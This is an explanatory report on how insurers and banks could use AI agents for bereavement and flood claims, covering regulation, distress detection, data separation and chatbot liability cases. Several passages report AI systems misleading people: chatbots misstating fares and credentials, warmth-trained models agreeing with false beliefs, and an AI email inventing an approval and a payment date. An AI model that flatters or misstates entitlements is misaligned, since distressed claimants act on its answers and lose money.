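| Group life cover, bought by an employer | Within 36 days | The count usually starts only when the employer passes on the claim |
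| Over-50 plans | Within 20 days at about half the firms | Smaller sums, often with guaranteed acceptance |

An average of 122 days is four months, and some families will have waited much longer. A term policy is often meant to cover a mortgage, so a surviving partner may have to make several mortgage payments while waiting for the claim to be paid. The delay can therefore cost the family money even though the payout is fixed.

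The insurers blamed slow documents and a shortage of experienced claims assessors. New assessors need three to six months of training and up to a year to become fully proficient. An AI agent could help with the documents by asking for the right ones on the first call and chasing them. But it cannot make a doctor send medical records, and if assessors remain scarce, it may only be able to tell people that they are still waiting. By December 2025 many insurers had started accepting new claims online, more had digital ways of verifying a death, and some were experimenting with electronic checks of death records. These changes may help a widow more than a sympathetic voice would, because each removes a step from the claims process.

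Insurers also measured their service in ways that could hide delays. Some set targets for the full claim, others set them for individual stages, and a few set targets so loose that they were unlikely to miss them. If a claim passes through six teams, each with a target of five working days, every team can meet its target while the family waits six weeks, not counting the time the insurer spends waiting for documents. Most firms still missed some of their own targets, in some cases for up to 12 months.

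The seven banks and building societies had similar problems. The FCA reports that in their bereavement and power of attorney cases, some staff did not acknowledge a customer's noticeable distress. Customers had to repeat information to different people, and some cases stalled or disappeared because the bank had "lost" them in its systems. Staff sometimes did not know what to do when a customer urgently needed money. In some cases, fraud controls left customers and their representatives unable to pay essential bills for long periods.

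The same review also found that most of the firms had dedicated bereavement teams, and some kept central records that let staff across the business see a customer's needs. A few held forums where staff could agree individual solutions for cases that did not fit the policy. Problems often arose because staff didn't use a good system the bank already had. Some call handlers, for example, never looked at the support needs already on the customer's profile. An AI agent with access to the record could check it at the start of every call, which is one of its clearer advantages over a busy employee. But if the bank keeps its records in five unconnected systems, the agent will lose cases too.

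The FCA does not report how many cases contained each failure, so the review shows that these failures happened at established banks under the Duty, but not how common they were. A survey gives a better idea of the overall experience, with only 47% of bereaved customers feeling they had received the support they needed from financial firms. The FCA cited this figure when it announced a new review of how investment firms treat bereaved customers. In May 2026 it began contacting platforms, advisers and wealth managers, and it planned to publish its findings later in the year. It was examining the whole process from the report of a death to the transfer of the investments, including the fees that firms charge on a dead person's account.

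### Did the rules make a difference?

The guidance and the Duty probably changed how firms work. Banks refined their procedures after the Duty took effect, and firms told the FCA that it had renewed their attention to vulnerable customers. It is harder to say whether customers gained, because the FCA applied FG21/1 to the whole industry at once and left no similar firms outside it for comparison. The Duty allowed a partial comparison, because it applied to current products a year before it applied to those no longer on sale. But few life insurers recorded complete claim times for each type of product, so it would have been hard to measure delays this way.

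The guidance's effect is hard to separate from other changes over the same years. It appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic, which increased deaths and pushed customer service online, and inflation then left more households with little in reserve. A fall in waiting times since 2021 would be weak evidence that the guidance worked, because online notification and electronic checks can speed up claims under any set of rules. A persistent gap between vulnerable customers and others doesn't prove that the guidance failed, since the gap might have widened without it.

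Better identification of vulnerable customers can also improve the figures without changing anyone's experience. Suppose a bank records 100 customers as vulnerable and 40 of them are dissatisfied. After new training, its staff also recognise 100 people with milder difficulties, of whom 10 are dissatisfied. The dissatisfaction rate among recorded vulnerable customers falls from 40% to 25%. The rate can also rise if staff begin to notice people in severe distress whom they used to miss. A payer that introduces an AI agent to detect vulnerability will face this problem straight away, and should not compare figures from before and after the launch as if they covered the same people.

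The FCA's reviews of vulnerability and bereavement cover speed, communication, record-keeping and satisfaction. Their largest omission is that they do not compare what vulnerable claimants received with what others received for similar losses. This matters little for a life policy, which pays a fixed sum, but a great deal for a flooded house, where a satisfied claimant may still be underpaid.

### Australia and the United States

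Australia also asks insurers to take extra care of vulnerable customers, but mainly through codes the industry wrote. The 2020 General Insurance Code of Practice covers home and car insurers, among others, and lists circumstances that can make someone vulnerable, including poor health, family violence and language barriers. It encourages customers to tell their insurer if they need help. The FCA's finding that only four in ten people do so suggests that this approach can miss many who need help. A separate code covers life insurers. Australian law also requires licensed firms to handle claims efficiently, honestly and fairly, a duty the regulator can enforce in court.

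Many Australians hold life cover through a pension fund, so a relative often claims from the fund's trustee. In a March 2025 report, *Taking ownership of death benefits*, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reviewed ten trustees and found much the same faults as the FCA had found at British life insurers. None of the ten monitored how long a claim took from beginning to end. The fastest closed 48% of claims within 90 days and the slowest 8%. In 78% of the files ASIC examined, problems within the trustee's control had caused delay. That month ASIC also sued AustralianSuper, the country's largest pension fund, alleging that it had mishandled thousands of death claims. A lawsuit gives firms a stronger incentive to improve than a list of good practices does, but it usually comes years after the families needed the money.

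In the United States, the rules mostly prohibit particular practices. State regulators share a model law on unfair claims settlement, and states have adopted their own versions. The model law forbids conduct such as misrepresenting what a policy covers, failing to respond promptly, and forcing people to sue by offering them much less than they are due. It has no separate category for vulnerable customers and does not require that they fare as well as others.

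Compliance is easier to check under the American approach. A regulator can compare a letter with the policy or count the days before a reply, and an insurer can program an AI agent to meet every deadline. But a list of forbidden acts may not cover the flood agent that never asks about the shed, since that agent misrepresents nothing and answers at once. The UK standard covers that case in principle, because people who are too upset to remember the lawnmower receive less than those who aren't. In practice, it depends on insurers comparing outcomes for these groups, which most of the 29 firms could not show they were doing. The best arrangement would probably combine fixed rules for acts that a regulator can easily spot with a duty on outcomes for the rest.

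### How the FCA applies its rules to AI

The FCA does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI, and says existing frameworks already deal with many of the risks. It argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date, while a duty to achieve good outcomes covers any technology. But firms have to work out what that duty means for a new kind of system. *Law & AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins published by LawFuel, reports that firms welcomed the absence of new rules but found the old ones hard to apply in untested situations. Early in 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

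In July 2026, the FCA published the Mills Review, a study it had commissioned on AI in retail financial services. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the review makes seven recommendations, and that the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes named senior managers answerable for what their firms do would stay unchanged. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review, looking ahead to 2030, expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive through techniques such as cloned voices and synthetic identities. This could make life harder for honest claimants. Banks already struggle to balance fraud checks against a bereaved family's need for cash, and payers worried about cloned voices will want more proof from people who really are bereaved.

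In October the regulator said it was including six of the recommendations in existing work and planned to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). On 19 October it published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice, based partly on projects in which firms try out systems under its supervision. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny to follow and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the regulator's expectations. The FCA paper also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026). If one supplier's agent takes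 most of an insurer's claims calls and fails on the night of a flood, the insurer may have too few trained people left to answer them.

The regulator followed this on 24 November with a statement on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even when another company supplies the agent. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work both in ordinary use and under stress. A UK insurer that bought a claims agent could not excuse an incomplete flood claim by blaming the supplier's model. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Keeping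 settlement ranges and releases out of a claims agent's reach would be one such limit.

The November statement also covers customers who use their own agents to deal with firms. Firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Albu adds that a business may need the FCA's authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. A British equivalent of Mighty, whose agent negotiates for injured people, would have to consider whether it needs authorisation, because the FCA already regulates claims management companies. These requirements would slow the spread of such agents but would also give claimants somewhere to complain if an agent accepted a bad offer.

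The FCA's most specific endorsement of AI for vulnerable customers predates both papers. In its review of banks, the FCA described the use of speech analytics as good practice. This software picks out remarks that suggest vulnerability, either during a call or afterwards. It is there in case the employee on the phone misses something, so the FCA was not endorsing an AI agent that takes the call itself. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* praises the review of recordings but warns that automation can remove the nuance that vulnerable customers get from a person, and can build in assumptions that harm a particular group. An insurer whose AI agent answers the phone would need a separate check for what the agent missed, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same model.

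AI agents could make the comparison between groups of customers that the Duty calls for much easier. Human call handlers often fail to record that a customer was grieving or confused, whereas an agent can keep a full transcript and link it to the payment. The insurer would have to let its auditors see details of illness and bereavement but hide those details from the staff who value the claim. It could then find out whether distressed claimants receive less than others for the same loss.

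## Opening the conversation and recognising distress

An insurer can compare how distressed claimants fare only if it notices who they are, and that depends a lot on how the call begins. A claimant who isn't sure whether she is talking to a person, or can't reach one, may never mention that she has nowhere to sleep.

### The first two minutes

The agent should start by saying that it is an AI and naming the company it works for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required suppliers to design agents so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that this exception applies only when an average person in the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". A claims line with a fluent artificial voice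 could rarely rely on it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. In the UK, the FCA's November statement on AI agents warned firms to communicate transparently, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*.

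Next, the agent should explain how to reach a person, so that a caller who wants one doesn't have to describe the death twice. According to Digital Insurance's *AI adds an unexpected trait to loss-claim calls*, Branch Insurance, a US company, handles 85% of first reports through a digital channel or a voice AI, but lets policyholders file without the voice AI. Callers can use that option only if they know about it.

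The agent should then ask about urgent needs before asking for a policy number. After a flood, it should ask whether everyone is safe and has somewhere to stay. After a death, it can ask whether any bill is due this week, such as a deposit for the funeral. Many claims lines check the caller's identity first. That makes sense before a payment, but the agent doesn't need to know who someone is to tell them to stay away from wet sockets. The whole opening takes about ten seconds and could be: "I'm an AI agent working for your home insurer. You can ask for a person at any point. Is everyone safe, and do you have somewhere to stay tonight?"

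After that, the agent should ask only for what it needs to open the claim. For a death, this is the dead person's name, the date of death, the caller's name and relationship to the person, and a way to get in touch. Questions about the cause of death can usually wait for the certificate. For a flood, a short description is enough. The agent should leave the full inventory, including the loft and the shed, for a later call when the claimant has had a chance to look, but the insurer has to make sure that call happens.

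Some suppliers prefer a longer conversation. Liberate, which sells a voice agent called Nicole to insurers, says the agent asks hurricane victims whether everybody is okay and lets them talk for as long as they like. Its president, Tom Freeland, argues that insurers should compare the agent with an unanswered phone or their worst call handler. That comparison is fair on the night of a hurricane, but someone who talks for twenty minutes may mention a lost job or a failing marriage, which the insurer then has on record. Mishcon de Reya notes that one notice at the start is usually enough under the EU guidelines, but that vulnerable people will probably need reminders. A good time to give one is when a caller starts to confide things the claim doesn't require.

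### Four ways to notice distress

The best evidence of distress is usually what the claimant says. The Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff V2*, written for people who collect debts for the UK government, lists cues such as forgetfulness, anger, unrelated questions and passing mentions of illness. In *Disclosure experiences*, Fitch, Holloway and D'Arcy (2022) drew on interviews with 14 people who had experienced mental health problems and debt, and 20 staff and managers at debt collection firms. They found that some disclosures come from a relative or support worker, while others slip out when a customer is frustrated and may never be repeated. One customer waited about a year before mentioning a mental health problem. An agent that processes every sentence has an advantage in catching such remarks over an employee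 who is listening and typing at once.

Software can also analyse the caller's voice. Dean Sivley, president of Berkshire Hathaway Travel Protection, told an industry conference in June 2026 that AI can detect "inflection and urgency" and route calls accordingly. These signals are ambiguous, though. A caller may be shouting because the line is bad, and some newly bereaved people sound calm.

A third source is data the company already holds. The government toolkit mentions missed payments, disability benefits and earlier notes about vulnerability, and the FCA found that some banks use transaction patterns to identify customers who may be at risk. A home insurer also knows which of its policyholders live on a flooded street. Few of them would mind if it used this to offer a hotel, but they may mind if an agent brings up their missed payments.

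The agent can also ask, since few people volunteer this kind of information. About one in seven consumers with a mental health problem had told their financial services firm about it, according to Credit Connect's *Only 14% of consumers with a mental health problem*. In D'Arcy (2022), one person explained that firms never asked, and another worried about who would have access to the information. Grant Thornton's *Vulnerable customers* cites FCA research in which people who were uncomfortable discussing their circumstances often felt embarrassed or feared being offered a worse deal.

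The toolkit advises staff that most customers won't object to a polite question about how they are. It suggests asking whether everything is OK, and leaving the offer to talk open if the customer declines. A claims agent could instead ask, "Would anything make this easier, such as a call at another time or letters in larger print?" The claimant can answer that without revealing an illness.

### Detection errors and base rates

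Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 calls, 3,000 of them from vulnerable people who need extra help. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the vulnerable callers, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it doesn't flag 90% of the others. It will catch 2,400 vulnerable callers, miss 600, and wrongly flag 700 of the other 7,000 callers. About 77% of its 3,100 flags will be correct.

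When a danger is rare, even a better detector can raise mostly false alarms. If 20 of the 10,000 callers are in immediate physical danger, perhaps from a violent partner or from live electricity in a flooded house, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity catches 18 of them. It also raises false alarms on 2% of the other 9,980 calls, or about 200, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The insurer could set the detector to require stronger evidence, but it would then probably miss more than two of the people in danger.

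An agent can therefore act on a weak signal when a mistaken response would do little harm. If it slows down, asks shorter questions and offers a written summary, the 700 people flagged by mistake will hardly notice. Calling the police or a relative is far more intrusive, so on a weak signal the agent should first ask a question, such as "You mentioned water near the sockets. Are you in the house now?" The answer would resolve most of the 200 false alarms. Asking won't always work, since a violent partner may be listening, and the agent shouldn't treat a hesitant "no" as proof of safety. If a caller says plainly that she is in danger, the agent doesn't need to ask whether she means it. A caller who may be suicidal needs to talk to a person, and the later section on handovers covers how to respond.

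For ordinary support, the 600 missed callers are a bigger problem than the 700 false flags. The simplest remedy is to ask every caller whether anything would make the claim easier. If half of the missed callers say yes, the insurer reaches 2,700 of the 3,000. On a line that takes only death claims, where almost everyone has been bereaved, the insurer could offer every caller the same basic help and would not need a detector to decide who gets it.

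These accuracy figures are illustrative, and the conference report gives no error rates for real systems. An insurer should measure its own detector's accuracy separately for different accents, ages and languages, because an average sensitivity of 80% could hide a much lower figure for callers who speak English as a second language.

### TEXAS, a protocol for disclosures

Noticing a problem helps little if the agent handles it badly. Many UK firms train staff to use a protocol called TEXAS, which Timpson (2020) credits to the Royal College of Psychiatrists and the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity. According to Fitch and colleagues, it dates from 2010 and responded to research which found that 20% of frontline staff did not record mental health disclosures, 33% rarely or never asked about the customer's situation, and 47% did not comply with data protection law. The Money Advice Trust's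 *Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the charity has trained more than 60,000 staff since 2011, including in what they should and shouldn't record.

The protocol has five steps, which staff can take in any order. An AI agent can carry out at least part of each.

| Step | What staff do | What an AI agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | Thank the customer for sharing the information | Say so in one plain sentence |
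| Explain | Say how the firm will use the information and who will see it | Give the same accurate explanation every time, if the insurer enforces those limits |
| eXplicit consent | Ask permission to record the information | Read back the proposed note, ask permission and store the answer, or postpone this if the caller is too upset to follow |
| Ask | Find out how the situation affects the customer | Ask one or two practical questions, and pass a confused or complicated case to a person |
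| Signpost | Refer the customer to help inside or outside the firm | Offer help from an approved list and make simple arrangements during the call |

For example, a widow might say that her husband did all the paperwork and that she has had panic attacks since he died. The agent thanks her and asks whether it may save the note "prefers short letters and one question at a time" to help colleagues communicate with her. It also asks whether anyone is helping her with the claim. Colleagues can act on the note without knowing about the panic attacks.

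The consent step is harder for an AI agent than for an employee. Fitch (2022) quotes a consumer who said people might be happy to tell the person on the phone about a problem but unhappy to know it was on their file. An employee can hear about the panic attacks and write nothing down. An agent that works from a transcript has stored what the widow said before it asks permission, and most recorded phone lines have the same problem. If she says no, the insurer needs a way to delete or lock that part of the transcript and the recording.

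UK firms can also record some health information without consent. *Recording disclosure* (Fitch, Holloway and D'Arcy, 2022) explains that a firm may do this to protect the economic wellbeing of an adult at economic risk who cannot protect it because of illness, injury or disability. This might apply to a claimant whose dementia prevents her from giving consent. But if a firm asks for explicit consent and the person refuses, it cannot then switch to another legal basis for the same data. It may still be able to record the support the person needs, as long as the note doesn't imply a health condition.

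Some of the staff Fitch and colleagues interviewed warned that working through a protocol like a checklist sounds robotic. A language model can vary its wording, but customers mainly wanted what they said to lead to some change. In a survey the researchers cite, three in ten people who told a financial firm about a mental health problem received no offer of extra help. Capital One, a credit card company, addresses this by showing its staff a list of available support during the call. An agent connected to such a list could change the format of a claimant's letters or book a callback before the call ends.

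Before insurers use TEXAS for claims, they need to change the "explain" step so that the agent can promise a claimant that nobody who decides what her claim is worth will see what she has said. Much of the experience behind TEXAS comes from debt collection, where customers who reveal hardship may get more time to pay, whereas a claimant negotiating over an injury may get less money if she reveals it.

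### Sympathy from a machine

People value sympathy less when they think it comes from a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who rated the same AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an experiment in which Perry's team asked about 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience. The team told half that ChatGPT would reply and the other half that a person would, although AI wrote every reply. Those who thought they had heard from a person reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

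The gap came mainly from messages that emphasised shared feeling and care. Rubin and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings when they suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped a human reply. An insurer whose staff send messages drafted by AI, as Allstate's do, may therefore lose some of the benefit of a human signature. In another experiment, 40% of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a reply from a human, though few people with an urgent claim, such as one for a flooded kitchen, would do the same.

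A more recent review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, describes two opposing effects. People rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but they rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Many still prefer human empathy even when they rate the AI's words more highly or have to wait for a person. The review doesn't establish which effect would be stronger for a claimant who knows she is talking to an AI. Also, the people in Rubin's studies were not asking anyone for money.

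These findings give insurers a commercial reason to be vague about whether a caller is talking to an AI, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. They also suggest that agents should express sympathy briefly and then move on to the funeral payment, which is worth the same whether a person or an AI arranges it. An agent can say "I'm sorry about your husband's death" as an ordinary courtesy, but it should not say "I know how you feel", because that is false and is the kind of statement that loses the most value when people know an AI made it.

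### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

Voice analysis brings extra legal duties in the EU. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images or voice recordings. AKOS's *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the Act classes these systems as high-risk and bans them only in workplaces and education. The definition covers a detector that infers grief from a trembling voice, but not one that only searches a transcript for words such as "funeral", although data protection law still applies to that search. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines treat an "angry attitude" the same way as an "angry emotion", so relabelling an emotion as an attitude doesn't take a system outside the definition.

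Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people they use it on. This applies whether the software analyses a call live or afterwards. According to the European Commission, the rule doesn't require the company to say why it is using the software. A claimant could therefore be told that software is analysing her voice, but not whether the insurer wants to find her a specialist or estimate how badly she needs the money.

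The EU postponed the heavier duties for high-risk systems in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric systems.

The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace also affects claims lines, because callers often speak to an employee. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* concludes that a company may analyse its customers' emotions but needs safeguards against detecting those of its workers. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* lists voice systems that track call centre employees' emotions among the banned uses. When an AI agent transfers a call to an employee, the insurer should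 switch off the voice analysis or limit it to the caller's voice.

For most claims, the caller's words and a direct question are probably enough to recognise distress. In its review of banks, the FCA praised speech analytics that picked out things customers had said, which doesn't require inferring anything from tone. An insurer that also wants to analyse voices should first show that this finds people in need whom the simpler methods miss.

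### Keeping distress data away from the offer

The fear of a worse deal is reasonable even if the insurer means no harm. Suppose an insurer trains software on complete files from past claims to recommend first offers, and rewards it for low settlements. If bereaved claimants have tended to accept the first offer, the software may learn to recommend a lower one whenever a file mentions a funeral.

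Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator encourages consumers to consider what personal information they share with an autonomous service. This is sensible for someone shopping for a loan, but a claimant who follows it may not ask for help she needs. The insurer would do better to make disclosure safe by keeping two records.

The support record would hold the claimant's practical needs, her consent and the names of people who may speak for her. The valuation record would hold the policy, the description of the loss and the evidence for it. The software and staff who set the offer would see only the valuation record. The insurer would also have to keep less obvious sources of information from them, including call recordings, AI-written summaries, distress scores and even the length of the first call. If an agent later presents the offer, it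 should not have the first conversation in its memory.

The main objection is that good support depends on shared records. The FCA counted sharing them as good practice at the banks it reviewed. For example, an adjuster who visits a flooded house needs to know that the owner is deaf. Fitch and colleagues similarly argue that a firm recording the minimum for data protection should still record something, because customers don't want to explain their situation repeatedly.

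The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by giving the adjuster the instruction without the reason. The adjuster can see "book a sign language interpreter" or "phone her daughter first" without reading about a breakdown. Urgency is harder to hide, but the support team could arrange emergency payments itself. A fixed rule could set the deadline for the valuation, so that the adjuster sees a due date as on any other claim.

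The separation will never be complete. In a small firm, the same adjuster may comfort the claimant, inspect the damage and propose a figure. The firm can still keep distress data out of its pricing software and have a colleague who has never spoken to the claimant check the amount. In some injury claims, psychological harm is also part of the loss, so the valuer needs evidence of it. The valuer should rely on what the claimant chooses to submit for that purpose, perhaps after taking advice, and not on remarks she made to an AI agent on the night of the accident.

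## Telling the claimant what is owed

After the first questions, the claimant will want to know how much she will receive. A wrong answer can cost her money, because people book flights, order funerals and turn down other help based on what a payer tells them. Courts and tribunals have started to make companies cover these losses, and the best-known case arose after a death.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

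Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline does not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied on 17 November. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

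Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. This requires the customer to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, since a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. On that reasoning, an insurer could not easily excuse a wrong answer about cover by pointing to the policy booklet.

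The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $670.88, but the decision contains two $10 addition errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the cost of the outbound flight at the reduced fare. Both errors reduced the damages. If a careful adjudicator can make such errors in a three-page calculation, a claims agent should leave its arithmetic to ordinary software.

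The case has limited weight as a precedent. McKeen (2024), in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. An insurer that produced its policy wording and test records would have a better chance of winning.

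The remedy is also limited, because damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer where she would have been without the wrong statement, not to make the statement true. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a flooded family that their policy covers a hotel, and they spend £4,000 on one when they could have stayed with relatives. They may recover the £4,000. If the agent wrongly says the policy covers a garden wall, and they spend no money as a result, they may recover nothing.

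### Later rulings

Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and cites an older US case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. German courts have since taken a similar view of AI.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate material. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court considered the chatbot a technical means of communication. It found that the company had enough control over the chatbot because it had easily fixed the problem after the first complaint,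 by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The law firm CMS reports that the company would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Later that month, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements in AI-written overviews, which it treated as the operator's own content.

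No English court appears to have decided such a case. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes it as non-binding guidance. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the taskforce considers liability for a misstatement more likely where a company presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. A claims agent is presented this way from its first sentence, which names the insurer it works for.

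DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US ruling by June. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, which means liable even if they were careful. This goes a little beyond the two cases it discusses. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and the Hamm court ordered the company to stop making the statements but did not compensate any patient.

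Moffatt also had a screenshot. Someone who hears a wrong figure from a voice agent has only her memory, while the insurer has the recording.

### Why sympathy can damage accuracy

A company can make an agent less accurate by trying to make it kinder. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer. *Nature* published the final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), with slightly different figures.

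The researchers collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

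The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, or about one extra wrong answer for every 13 questions. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When a message combined emotion with a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models were more likely to agree with the belief, and their error rate was 12.1 points higher than that of the originals. The paper's summary gives a figure of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

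Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, apart from one drop by the smallest model, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as before or better. The researchers suggest that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and that models may learn warmth and agreement together from human writing.

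A grieving claimant may well be both sad and mistaken. A widow might say, "He always told me it paid double for an accident." An agent with the fault Ibrahim and colleagues found would tend to agree with her.

An insurer may instruct a model to be kind rather than retrain it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested instructions, on three of the models. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining, though one model's accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Their instructions asked for much more than courtesy, including empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They did not test an agent that offers one sentence of condolence and then reads an amount from a record. Such an agent should be safer because it doesn't have to answer from memory, but it could still misinterpret a policy term in the claimant's favour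 to avoid disappointing her.

All five models date from 2024 and are far behind those insurers can buy now. Newer models generally make fewer factual errors, but that doesn't show the gap between warm and plain versions has closed, because the warm models in the study also passed the standard tests. Until someone repeats the experiment on current models, an insurer should assume its own agent might have the problem and compare the agent's answers with and without the sympathetic instructions.

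### False promises and missing money

An agent that reassures too much usually ends up promising money that nobody has agreed to pay. Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026), a training article from an education provider, gives an invented example. An employee asks AI for a reassuring email about storm damage. According to the draft, the insurer has approved the claim, the deductible (the part of the loss the customer pays) is $1,000, and payment will arrive next week. In fact, nobody has decided whether the policy covers the damage, the deductible is $5,000, and the AI made up the payment date.

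The opposite error, leaving out money that the payer owes, is harder to detect. A claimant discovers a false promise when the payment doesn't arrive, but an heir can't complain about an account she has never heard of, and the payer has little financial reason to look for it.

National Savings and Investments (NS&I), the UK's state-owned savings provider, made this error on a large scale. When a customer died, its staff searched for the person's accounts and repaid what they found. But in March 2026 the minister responsible told Parliament that the search had missed some savings spread across several customer profiles or computer systems, even where the name, address and date of birth matched (Bell, 2026). Families received part of the money and had no way to know there was more.

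NS&I reviewed more than 34 million records to find the affected estates. Its first estimate was up to 37,500 estates and £476 million, which it cut in May to 34,000 and £367 million. Flanagan's *NS&I repays £3m after bereavement failures* gives a later figure of just under 30,300 estates and up to £181.9 million, an average of about £6,000 each. In May, NS&I (2026) reported around two million bereavement claims over the previous ten years. If all the errors fell in that period, they affected about 1.5% of claims. At that rate, an auditor who thoroughly rechecked 50 random claims would have almost an even chance of finding no errors.

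NS&I has been slow to correct the error. In its delivery plan, NS&I (2026) promises each estate the missing savings plus either the interest earned since the error or interest at the Bank of England's base rate plus one percentage point, whichever is higher. Estates can also reclaim reasonable legal costs, and the government has exempted the repaid savings from inheritance tax. By 18 November, NS&I had written to only 795 of the up to 15,600 estates it intends to contact, according to IBTimes UK's *NS&I Owes 30,300 Families £181.9M After Error* (2026). It expects to finish in the first half of 2027.

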